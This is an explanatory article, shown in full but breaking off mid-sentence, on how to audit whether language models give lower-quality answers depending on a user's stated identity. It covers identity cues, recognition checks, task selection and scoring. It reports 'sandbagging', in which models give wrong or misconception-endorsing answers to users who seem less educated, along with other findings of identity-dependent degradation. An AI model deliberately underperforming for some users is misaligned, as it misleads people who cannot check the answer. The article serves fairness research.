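# Measuring whether a language model's output quality varies with the stated identity of the user

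## What is being measured and why refusal rates do not capture it

A language model can answer the same question differently depending on the information it has about the person asking. Often the difference is harmless, such as a plainer word or a warmer greeting. Researchers audit models to find out whether some people also get worse help.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot what a $200 coat costs after a shop cuts the price by 20 percent and later raises the new price by 20 percent. The chatbot has a note that one of them is an accountant and the other left school at fourteen. It gives the accountant the correct answer, $192, and gives the other user $200, a natural wrong guess. Both replies are polite, confident and about equally long. Anyone counting refusals would record both questions as answered and see no difference between the two users.

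### Prompts, memory and chance

A prompt is the text that a model receives and responds to. In a chat product the user types only part of it. The company that runs the product usually puts a system prompt in front, a block of standing instructions. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, give the best-known example, the line "You are a helpful assistant". Many products also add stored memory: short statements about the user that the software has extracted from earlier conversations. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest arrangement as

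$$p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q]$$

where $\mathcal{M}_u$ is the list of memories about user $u$, $q$ is the new question, and the bars mean that the software joins the two end to end. The fact that somebody left school at fourteen therefore reaches the model as one more line of text, next to a question about a coat.

A language model's answer is a random draw. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software samples from them, so the same prompt can produce a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. A difference between single answers to two users therefore doesn't prove that their stated identities caused it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, shows how easily such differences can mislead. It examined a request for project ideas in "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes took to mean education and sometimes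 engineering. The mix of the two shifted with the user's name, but changing "5" in the request to "some" eliminated the difference between names. Turning the randomness down does not remove it entirely. In *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), the software always took the most probable next word, and the scores still varied slightly from run to run.

Auditors ask many questions, many times, usually taken from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. MMLU, which is used throughout this literature, consists of multiple-choice questions in subjects from natural science to law. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and MBPP has small programming tasks.

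Two terms can now be exact. A *stated identity* is whatever the prompt, the stored memory or the system prompt conveys about the user, or about the organisation the model is working for. A *quality gap* is a difference in correctness, security or completeness between answers to the same task under two stated identities. Security belongs in the definition because code can run perfectly and still contain a hole that an attacker could use, a possibility that reports about the Chinese model DeepSeek have raised. In symbols, if $s(Y)$ is the score of an answer $Y$ to task $t$, the gap between identities $i$ and $j$ is

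$$\Delta_t(i,j) = \mathbb{E}[s(Y)\mid t,i] - \mathbb{E}[s(Y)\mid t,j]$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average over repeated draws.

### What may change with the user

At least four things can vary with a user's stated identity, and not all of them need to stay constant: whether the model answers, whether its answer is correct, how it words the answer, and what it recommends.

Correctness should stay constant across users wherever the right answer does not depend on who is asking. If a coat costs $192, for example, that is the right answer for everyone. Willingness to answer should also stay constant for ordinary tasks, though age is a fair exception for some requests. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) observed that mentioning the user was a minor steered models away from adult content, and few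 people would call that a defect.

The wording of an answer can vary more between users. A child and a chemist can reasonably get different explanations of the same reaction, as long as both are true. But simplifying creates a quality gap when it removes something the user needed. For example, an answer about a medicine that leaves out the warning about alcohol is less complete, however readable it is.

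It is hard to judge when recommendations should vary with identity. A vegetarian should get different recipes, but it is less clear whether someone with an Asian-sounding name should get different restaurants. Eloundou and colleagues found that models sometimes did suggest Asian restaurants to such users, and they set out the arguments for and against adapting to names. Nobody can reliably infer a person's background from a name, but some tailoring might serve users better on average. One way to avoid this dispute is to choose tasks where identity should not affect the answer. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked what salary a user should request, and included the job, company, location, education and experience in the question. Given those details, race and gender should not change the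 figure. If the question had left out experience, a model could have treated identity as a hint about it, and a difference would have been much harder to judge.

The same data can show differences on some of the four but not on others. Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy or clarity between male and female names, or between racial groups. They did find replies that reinforced harmful gender stereotypes, in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs overall but in more than 2 percent when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. An auditor who checked only correctness would have missed these stereotypes, which were not themselves evidence of lower accuracy.

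### What a refusal count leaves out

A refusal is a response that gives no substantive help with the task. Refusals are appealing as a measure partly because they are easy to count, but wrong answers also do harm and are harder to notice. When Gupta and colleagues instructed ChatGPT-3.5 to answer questions as a physically disabled person, its scores fell. Of its errors in that role, 58 percent were open abstentions, in which the model typically cited the disability as a reason for not answering. The other 42 percent were ordinary mistakes with no sign of their cause, and a refusal count would have missed them.

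Refusals and accuracy do not reliably move together either. Vijjini and colleagues tested models on harmful requests and, separately, on MMLU and other benchmarks. Most stated identities made Llama-2 70B slightly more likely to decline harmful requests. For the newer Llama-3.1 70B, the most noticeable effect was lower accuracy on MMLU. These models are all old now, and refusing a harmful request differs from refusing an arithmetic question. Still, nobody could have predicted the accuracy results from the refusal rates alone.

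The same study defines a summary score, "personalization bias", as the root-mean-square distance between a model's performance for each identity and its average over all identities. Performance can cover safety and accuracy at once, so a model that varied only in what it refused could get the same score as one that varied only in what it got wrong.

The opposite mistake is to mark a refusal as a wrong answer, which makes a cautious model look ignorant. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because a model that declines the hardest questions when one group asks them will look more accurate for that group on the rest. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which varied users' education, English proficiency and country of origin, therefore sorted every response as correct, incorrect or refused.

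### The user's identity and the model's role

In much of the older work on "personas", the researcher gives the identity to the model, with a prompt such as "You are a lawyer". Testing whether lawyers get better help requires a prompt that describes the user, such as "You are talking to a lawyer".

Gupta and colleagues ran a role-playing study in which they gave models 19 personas and tested the models on 24 sets of reasoning questions. ChatGPT-3.5 scored on average 33 percent lower, in relative terms, when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one. However, one of the study's three instructions required responses that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and a model following it may lower its performance to match a stereotype. The result is therefore good evidence that the stereotype exists in the model but weak evidence about what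 a disabled user would receive.

Zheng and colleagues compared sentences that describe the model's audience with sentences that assign the model a role, using 162 roles, 2,410 MMLU questions and nine openly available models. Describing the audience gave significantly better accuracy, though the difference was small. Most roles had no significant effect compared with the bare question, and none significantly improved accuracy. So findings about assigned roles do not automatically apply to descriptions of the user, and both kinds of sentence may have little effect on factual multiple-choice questions.

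Models can also mistake the user's stated identity for their own. When Vijjini and colleagues told models that the user was physically disabled, the replies often began "As a physically disabled person, I cannot answer". To find a wording that prevented this, they tried various system prompts and asked the models questions such as "Who are you?" and "Who am I?" Models claimed the identity as their own in 92.3 percent of checks when the prompt said "My identity is" followed by the identity. They never did so when it said "You are a helpful assistant. I am" followed by the identity, and they still identified the user correctly 92.3 percent of the time. An auditor who skips a check like this may measure role-play by accident.

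### Two ancestors: the fictitious applicant and the counterfactual person

The experimental side of the method comes from economics. In a correspondence audit, researchers send written applications from invented people and vary a signal of identity. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. They chose names that were distinctively White or African American in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not recognise as African American.

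In Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring study, résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, against 6.45 percent for résumés with African American names. The 3.20-percentage-point gap was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. Differences between the résumés could not explain the gap, because the researchers assigned the names at random. Each employer usually received four different résumés, not identical ones under two names as people often say, and a given résumé carried a White name for some employers and an African American name for others. With a language model, a tester can make a stricter comparison by submitting exactly the same task twice in separate sessions and changing only the identity. Researchers call two such prompts a prompt pair.

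Two features of Bertrand and Mullainathan's study also apply to testing language models. First, the evidence of discrimination came from a minority of employers. About 88 percent treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody back, while 8.4 percent favoured White applicants and 3.5 percent favoured African American ones. Second, as Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged, a name only suggests race, and some employers may not have noticed it.

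Their outcome, though, was a callback, which is closer to a refusal rate than to a quality gap because it records whether the applicant got a response, not how good it was. A callback also involves a decision about a person, while the concern with chatbots is fairness toward the user asking for help, which Eloundou and colleagues call "first-person fairness."

The theoretical side comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Their idea is that a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different group. Take a person whose protected attribute, such as race, has the value $a$ and whose other observed facts are $x$. Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the output that the system would give if that person's attribute were set to $a'$, and $P$ for probability, which is needed because some of the person's background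 is unobserved. The system is counterfactually fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x,a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x,a)$$

for every output $y$ and every value $a'$ that the attribute could take. Both sides concern the same person. On the right, the attribute keeps its actual value. On the left, it switches to $a'$ and its consequences follow. To calculate that side, one infers the person's likely background from the observed facts, replaces the attribute, and recomputes the output.

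"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they drive no worse than anyone else. The insurer overcharges them even though it never looks at race. Similarly, a prompt with the user's name removed can still signal their identity through dialect.

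A prompt pair makes the calculation much easier because the tester writes the input and can change it. But it measures something narrower. In Kusner and colleagues' definition, changing the attribute also changes whatever depends on it, and a person with a different upbringing might phrase the question differently or ask something else. A prompt pair usually keeps the question the same. Eloundou and colleagues list this as one limit of their name-swapping method, which cannot capture the effects of writing style and choice of topic.

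Counterfactual fairness also doesn't measure whether the output is any good. A model that wrongly told every user the coat cost $200 would satisfy it, so an audit needs to compare answers with the correct one as well as with each other. But the definition is stricter than requiring equal quality, since even changing the greeting based on the user's identity violates it.

Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness largely reduces to demographic parity, the simpler requirement that each group have the same distribution of outcomes. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) later argued against this. In either case, an auditor has to distinguish differences in individual answers from differences in averages. A model could give nurses better answers than other users on algebra and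 worse ones on history, so that the averages are equal despite a gap on almost every question.

### From "sandbagging" to stored memory

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used the term "sandbagging" for a language model's tendency to endorse misconceptions, or give incorrect information, when the user appears less educated. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Perez's team described the user as "very educated" or "very uneducated" and asked questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One suggested cause is that human raters score a model's answers during training, and raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

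This evidence is now old, and it was limited even at the time. Perez and colleagues tested one trait on one benchmark, using models that were not publicly available. They also didn't report baseline scores for the same questions with no information about the user. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether the "uneducated" description lowered accuracy or the "educated" one raised it. Vijjini and colleagues describe sandbagging as models intentionally giving wrong answers to users who are unlikely to notice. A difference in scores shows that the answers changed but not why, so it cannot establish intent.

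In 2022 a user had to volunteer such a description, but assistants now keep one. One of OpenAI's stated aims for ChatGPT's memory is for users to be able to mention something once and have it carried into later chats. In June, Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that a new version of this memory was going to paying users in the United States and that free users would follow within weeks. Google's Gemini does something similar. In November, Davies (2026) described in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* a new screen where users can see and amend what Gemini has retained, including career details.

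*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) points out that many questions have nothing to do with facts about the user, yet those facts can still affect the answers. Pulipaka and colleagues paired sets of memories with questions from unrelated parts of life and tested 18 models. For the median model, an irrelevant memory distorted the response on 53 percent of these samples. Among the worst cases were memories about education and formative experiences that affected answers about health. The researchers had searched for combinations likely to cause trouble, so the 53 percent figure does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, and a distorted response is not necessarily incorrect.

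In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants judged answers to their own questions, some written with their own memories and some without. They did not consistently prefer the answers that used the memories, and they judged heavier personalisation less favourably. Automatic evaluators chose the personalised answers more often than the participants did.

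## Choosing how the model is told who the user is

An auditor comparing two groups of users must first decide how to convey to the model which group a user belongs to. An *identity cue* is the wording or signal that conveys this. The table gives one example of each main kind of cue, attached to the same request from somebody who has been losing weight for two days without knowing why and asks whether to see a doctor. The label, name, dialect and conversation examples come from the experiments of Tonneau and colleagues; the other two are illustrations.

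| Identity cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit label | "MEMORY: User is a Black male", then the question |
| Short biography | "I'm 52, I left school at sixteen and I drive a delivery van", then the question |
| Name in a memory line | "MEMORY: User name is Tyrone", then the question |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" |
| Earlier conversation | An exchange about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power, then the question |
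| Employer or location in the system prompt | "You assist the staff of a hospital in Lagos", then the question |

### What each cue carries

An explicit label comes closest to changing one thing at a time. If "White" replaces "Black" and the rest of the prompt stays the same, any systematic difference in the answers comes from that word. But people rarely label themselves this way when they write to a chatbot. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) examined 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model flagged 34.5 percent of the messages as containing personal information. Age accounted for 1.5 percent of the flagged messages and gender for 0.3 percent, or roughly one in 200 and one in 1,000 of all messages. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek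 and colleagues (2026) suggest another drawback, which is that when users volunteer their gender or race, a model may treat this as a request for a tailored answer.

A short biography conveys several details at once, which makes it more natural but harder to interpret. The van driver in the table differs from a surgeon in income, schooling and probably health, so if output quality differed between them, we could not tell which detail mattered. Having a language model write the biographies adds another problem, because models overload invented people with racial markers and culturally coded language, according to work by Venkit and colleagues that Weeber and colleagues cite.

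Still, people do disclose such details. Jobs and education made up 25 percent of the flagged messages in Zaman and Garimella's data, or nearly 9 percent of all messages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 300 frequent users, found personal data in 35 percent of conversations, and the rate was above 50 percent for job searches and email drafting. Users disclose some of it by accident, in documents they want help with. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found identifying information in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests, though some of that information may describe someone else.

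Putting the user's name in a memory line adds only a few words and resembles what products store. Eloundou and colleagues reported in 2024 that the user's name was the most common single entry in ChatGPT's memory, and that ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15 percent of a user's chats. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed ChatGPT memories from 80 users and found names stored for 63 percent of them. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of all entries without an explicit request.

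A name suggests more than one trait. Tonneau and colleagues chose the names that three published lists associate most strongly with a race. Their names for White men include Yitzchok and Stavros, and their names for Black men include Mamadou. These names may also suggest a religion or a family's country of origin. Some groups have no distinctive names. Weeber and colleagues used unisex names to stand in for non-binary users, then relabelled the group "unisex" because a unisex name does not show that a person is non-binary.

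Writing a prompt in dialect can signal the user's identity, but it also changes the wording of the request. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate their questions into African American Vernacular English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. They built the prompts from 546 separately translated pieces, and a native speaker checked all of them and corrected two. The translation kept every number and barely changed the length, but it slightly lowered the reading level and made some place names colloquial, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago. The comparison is also lopsided because the "White" version was in standard English, which many Black users write too. It is unclear how often people write to chatbots in dialect, but those who do may unintentionally signal their identity in every message.

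An earlier conversation is the most realistic cue, since the model receives one whenever a question is not the first in a chat. Conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged six exchanges. But this cue is also the worst at isolating the effect of the user's identity, because it changes other features of the prompt. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, it lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the collection of conversations used. It also made the text much more positive and polite, largely because it included the model's own earlier replies.

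An employer or location in the system prompt differs from the others because the company running the product writes it and may use the same text for every user. It describes the organisation directly and the person only indirectly. It can also change the task framing. For example, "a hospital in Lagos" changes the likely reader, the law and the available medicines as well as the nationality. Zaman and Garimella counted only what users typed, so their figures do not measure how often companies supply such facts. Users disclosed a location in about 4 percent of messages.

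The position of a cue may matter as much as its content. Weeber and colleagues found that cues had stronger effects in the user's message than in the system prompt, which they attribute to the user's message coming later. Neumann and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. Until somebody explains the disagreement, the safest choice is to put the cue where the product under test puts it.

### Whether different cues give the same result

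Tonneau and colleagues tested whether auditors can treat these cues as interchangeable. They expanded 501 advice questions compiled by Kearney and colleagues into 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. Labels, names, dialect and earlier conversations signalled that an American user was Black or White, and all except dialect also signalled gender. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 (with reasoning switched off) had to answer yes or no, or give a single dollar figure. The right answer did not depend on race or gender, so a difference between groups means that at least one group got worse answers, although the data do not show which.

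For each question $t$, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer:

$$d_{c,g}(t)=\bar{s}_{c,g}(t)-\bar{s}_{0}(t)$$

Here $\bar{s}_{c,g}(t)$ is the average answer when cue $c$ signals group $g$, and $\bar{s}_{0}(t)$ is the average for the no-identity baseline. They then correlated these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means the cues in two prompts shift the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

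The correlation was about 0.98 when the cue stayed the same and the group changed, but only about 0.66 when the group stayed the same and the cue changed. A model's answers therefore depended more on how the prompt conveyed race than on which race it conveyed. The three lists of names correlated with one another at about 0.99, although they had few names in common. Names and labels correlated at 0.84, while dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49.

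A correlation of 0.98 does not rule out a gap. If a model quoted every Black user exactly $1,000 less than every White user, the correlation would be perfect. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. These ratios stayed between about 0.92 and 1.08, so the differences were modest. The choice of cue had a larger effect. In a smaller set of repeated runs, GPT-5.2 recommended seeking care between 72 and 92 percent of the time, depending on the cue. Repeating the same prompts changed that rate far less, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points.

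With gaps this small, the choice of cue could decide which group appeared to do better. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with 95 percent confidence intervals that did not overlap. The result for gender was also eight out of nine.

Tonneau and colleagues then measured how often the result from a single cue departed from the majority direction across all the cues. It did so in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. They describe this as misstating the direction of the difference, which is slightly too strong, because the count includes cases where one cue showed no difference and the majority showed one. The majority is also not a neutral standard, because three of the seven or eight cues in each combination were lists of names, which nearly always agree with each other.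 It is therefore unsurprising that names rarely departed from the majority. Dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race, and earlier conversations in five.

Weeber and colleagues made a similar comparison with more models and attributes. Their six cues were names and labels, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and earlier conversations, either written by people or generated by a language model. The stated identities covered age, gender and race or ethnicity. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, on 1,666 questions and collected 10.5 million responses. They could check responses against known answers on two of the tasks, which were judging whether medical claims were true and predicting whether Reddit users had blamed the author of a post for a dispute.

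Weeber and colleagues report much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the raw answers, whereas Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the baseline. Differences between the questions are enough to make raw answers correlate. For example, a question about an executive's salary gets a higher figure than one about a museum assistant's under any cue.

The differences between groups were much less consistent. Eight tasks and three attributes gave 24 combinations in which each cue could produce a difference. Names in the system prompt produced a statistically significant difference in one of the 24, and labels in the user's message did so in 20. Human-written conversations, the most realistic cue, did so in nine, and another cue produced exactly the same pattern of differences in only two of those nine. Some differences reversed direction between cues. On the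 Reddit task, conversations often produced lower scores for White users and higher scores for Black users, while labels did the opposite.

Both papers find that the choice of cue can change the direction of a group difference, and both recommend using several cues. Both also find that models distinguish between groups much more when given explicit labels than when given names or conversations. The papers are not fully independent, because both took questions from Kearney and colleagues and conversations from a collection called PRISM. Weeber and colleagues also used other datasets, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to those questions.

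### Whether the model recognises the group

One reason cues disagree is that a model may not connect a cue with the group. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with a *recognition check*, a separate task in which they showed each model the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often the models correctly identified Black users.

| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
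|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, across three lists | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation, across two collections | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

These figures affect what a null result means. If names produce no gap in a model that infers the associated race 5 percent of the time, the result may apply only to users identified by name. It gives little indication of what would happen if the prompt made their race clear. The baseline also needs checking, because Llama and OLMo classified nearly every user as White when given no cue, which made "no identity" close to a White identity. GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

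A cue can also change a model's answers without the model recognising the identity it signals. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger differences in its answers than in those of either other model. Something about the language itself must have affected the answers. This inference is limited, though, because a model's answer to a direct question about race may not reveal everything that influences its advice.

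To separate these influences, Tonneau and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. In simplified form it was

$$y=\beta_1\,\text{inferred race}+\beta_2\,\text{cued race}+\beta_3\,\text{reading level}+\alpha_t+\varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $\alpha_t$ is a separate constant for each question, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. Cued race is the one the researchers meant to signal, and inferred race is the model's own guess. Reading level is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the school year needed to read a text. The salary results show how the three compare.

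| Change in recommended salary | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model infers Black, not White | +$427 | +$339 | +$1,239 |
| Cue signals Black, not White | +$164 | +$150 | +$238 |
| One more grade of reading level | +$110 | +$400 | −$254 |

Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of task and model, and inferred race was significant in seven. Including an earlier conversation in the prompt raised the reading level by about five grades. For GPT-5.2, that increase corresponds to a salary about $1,270 lower, enough to cancel the estimated effect of inferred race. An auditor who compared a prompt containing a conversation with a bare question could easily mistake one effect for the other.

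The regression is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the researchers assigned the cues, but the models decided which users to classify as Black. A name that a model recognises as Black may also have stronger associations with age or class than one it misses, so the effect attributed to inferred race could partly reflect those associations.

How well a model can identify a user also depends on how much of the user's history it has. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to identify users from a single PRISM conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Zaman and Garimella had much more text per person. Even after they removed messages in which users described themselves, Llama 3.3 70B did much better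 than that baseline on country and gender, usually from the first 5 percent of a user's history. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American, and it classified about half of the women as men. An audit that uses a woman engineer's chat history may therefore be testing how the model treats someone it classifies as a man.

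### Topic as a hidden driver

If models seldom identify the user's group from one conversation, something else must explain why earlier conversations change their advice. To examine this, Neplenbroek and colleagues added the same questions to more than 34,000 real conversations and tested three models. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

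The researchers compared how well users' demographics and the conversation's topic, emotions, politeness, reading level and other features predicted the model's answers. Topic was generally the best predictor. Conversations about luxury travel led Llama to recommend higher salaries, while those about budgets or job searches led to lower ones. Younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower figures. Similarly, discussing pets made the model more likely to recommend seeing a doctor, and users in Europe and the Americas discussed pets more.

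Topic explains only part of the variation in the salaries Gemma 3 12B gave PRISM users. Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic still got salaries that differed by $1,483 on average. The average difference was $1,677 when the topic changed and $1,508 when only the group changed. PRISM's topic categories are broad, which may account for some of the remaining variation.

To test whether a model treats people differently because of their identity, an auditor should make the two earlier conversations cover the same topic. Tonneau and colleagues did this in one of their two collections by matching the opening request. To find out what different groups receive in practice, the auditor should leave the topics as they are, since a lower figure given to a younger user because of a job search is still part of what that group receives. Weeber and colleagues did not control the content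 of their conversations, so some of the nine differences they found with human-written conversations could come from topic.

### Choosing the wording with the strongest reaction

When different identity cues give different results, researchers can try many wordings and keep the one that produces the largest gap. This is a reasonable way to learn whether a stated identity can affect a model at all. Large effects are easier to distinguish from noise, so the test needs fewer prompts. But the resulting figure describes only that wording and doesn't estimate how common or how large the gap is for users in general.

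Going by Weeber and colleagues' results, an auditor who put identity labels in the user's message would report differences in 20 of 24 comparisons, while one who used real conversations would report them in nine. The researchers warn that very explicit cues may therefore overstate the effects of personalisation.

Choosing the wording with the largest measured gap also inflates the result by chance. Suppose ten wordings have no effect, and each measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The largest of the ten gaps will still average about 1.5 points. Measuring the chosen wording again on new questions removes this inflation, but that wording may still have a larger effect than a typical one.

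An estimate for real users has to weight each cue by how often it reaches the model:

$$\Delta_{\text{users}}=\sum_c w_c\,\Delta_c$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the gap under cue $c$ and $w_c$ is the share of requests in which the model learns about the user that way. If a label produces a five-point gap but accompanies one request in a hundred, and the other cues produce none, the average gap is 0.05 points. The weights are hard to know. Counting messages understates them for products with memory, because one remark about a user's job can accompany every later question.

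### A procedure

1. Choose at least three cues before looking at any scores. Include an explicit label, the form in which the product really stores or receives user information, and a more natural signal such as dialect or an earlier conversation.

2. Prepare several versions of each cue. Weeber and colleagues used five wordings for each name and label, and Tonneau and colleagues drew names from three lists. If the audit is meant to estimate typical effects, keep the versions that produce no reaction.

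3. Run a recognition check in a separate session. Ask the model which group the user belongs to, allow "unknown" as an answer, and include the no-identity baseline. Check too that the model has not taken the identity as its own.

4. Record what else each cue changes, at least the prompt's length, reading level and topic. Match these between groups where possible.

5. Keep cues that fail the recognition check, but label them. A gap under such a cue may still affect real users, although the auditor cannot attribute it to the model knowing their group.

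6. Report the gap, its confidence interval and the recognition rate separately for each cue, along with any evidence of how often users reveal themselves that way. If the direction changes between cues, report that as a result and do not average it away.

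## Choosing tasks and scoring quality separately from refusal

Once the cues are ready, the auditor needs tasks that have the same right answer for everybody, like the question about the $200 coat.

### Tasks whose answer does not depend on the asker

For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They call a pair *invariant* if both versions should get the same response, *dependent* if a correct response has to take the identity into account, and *agnostic* if either approach is acceptable. A request for cooking instructions is invariant, a request for notable female film-makers is dependent, and a request for advice before a blind date is agnostic. About two thirds of the pairs were invariant, and only those give a clean test of whether quality varies with identity.

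A language model sorted the tasks, following rules that Demir and colleagues developed with domain experts. The team acknowledges that people could dispute the labels. It treats a medical question as dependent when identity changes a health or risk assessment, which means many natural-sounding medical questions do not count as invariant. The share of invariant tasks would probably be lower for an identity such as nationality or employer, which can change the relevant law, the units of measurement or the medicines on sale.

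The auditor can check a task by writing down the correct answer before adding any identity, then rereading the prompt with each identity in place. If an identity would lead a specialist to change the answer, the auditor should drop the task or add the missing fact to the question.

### What each format can detect

| Task | How to score it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice facts | Compare the chosen letter with the key | Reveals nothing about explanations or omissions |
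| Short free answers | Compare the number or name with the key | Strict matching can reject a correct answer in unusual wording |
| Code with hidden tests | Run the program on inputs the model has not seen | Code can pass every test and still be insecure |
| Security review of code | Try known attacks, run scanning software, or have a specialist or a language model inspect the code | Every method misses some flaws, and most report some false ones |
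| Open-ended advice | Check for a fixed list of points, or have people or a language model rate the answer | The score depends on the rater |

Formats near the top of the table give more reliable scores, but open-ended advice is closer to what many people want from a chatbot. Code is a good compromise if the auditor scores function and security together. A program that does nothing has no security flaw to exploit, so the most useful figure is the share of programs that both pass the functional tests and resist the attacks.

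Multiple-choice tests can miss differences that other formats reveal. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) made 720 comparisons between personas on MMLU questions. Only five differences were statistically significant, and two remained so after correction for multiple comparisons. When the user instead proposed an answer to the same questions and asked whether it was right, several models showed a significant difference between men and women. In every such case, the model accepted women's answers more often, even when they were wrong.

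The two experiments differed in more than format, because the personas in the first described the model and those in the second described the user. The second experiment still shows why an answer-checking task needs both right and wrong answers. A model that says "yes" more readily to women will look more accurate for them if the auditor supplies only right answers, and less accurate if only wrong ones.

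Demir and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a small model to treat paired prompts alike. One training method pushed the model towards the same next-word probabilities under both prompts. That model did well on yes/no and multiple-choice bias tests but considerably worse in open-ended writing, where its two responses began alike and then diverged. The judges of the open-ended writing knew the identity, so their own reactions to it may have affected the scores. Still, finding no difference on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a model gives equally good advice to different users.

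### Ceiling and floor effects

Suppose a stated identity makes a model slightly worse at everything. On very easy questions the model will still be right, and on hopeless ones it would have been wrong anyway. The loss shows up mainly on questions of middling difficulty. A standard model of test-taking makes this precise:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

where $a$ is the ability of whoever is answering and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. If the identity lowers $a$ by 0.4, the chance of a correct answer changes as follows.

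| Without the identity | With the identity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.1% | 9.9 points |
| 98% | 97.0% | 1.0 point |
| 2% | 1.3% | 0.7 points |

The same loss of ability lowers the score about ten times less on the benchmark that the model has nearly saturated, so an auditor would need roughly ten times as many questions to detect it with the same confidence. A saturated benchmark could still reveal a drop from 98 to 80 percent, but it can't rule out a modest gap. This limits the use of older benchmarks such as GSM8K, which leading models now answer almost perfectly. On four-option questions, the floor is 25 percent, which a model can score by guessing.

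To avoid both problems, the auditor can run the candidate questions several times with no stated identity and keep those that the model gets right between, say, 20 and 80 percent of the time. Some questions will land in that range by luck, so the auditor should measure the no-identity baseline with a fresh set of runs. The auditor also has to repeat the selection for each model, and any gap found applies to difficult questions, not everyday ones.

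Rating scales also have ceilings. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models rated answers from 1 to 10 and gave an average of about 8.5. Telling them to mark strictly lowered the average to about 5.5, which left more room for scores to rise.

### Separating refusals from wrong answers

Besides the correct, wrong and refused responses that Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted, the auditor should count unusable ones, which the software cut off or could not read. If the model receives $N$ questions, answers $n$ of them and gets $c$ right, then

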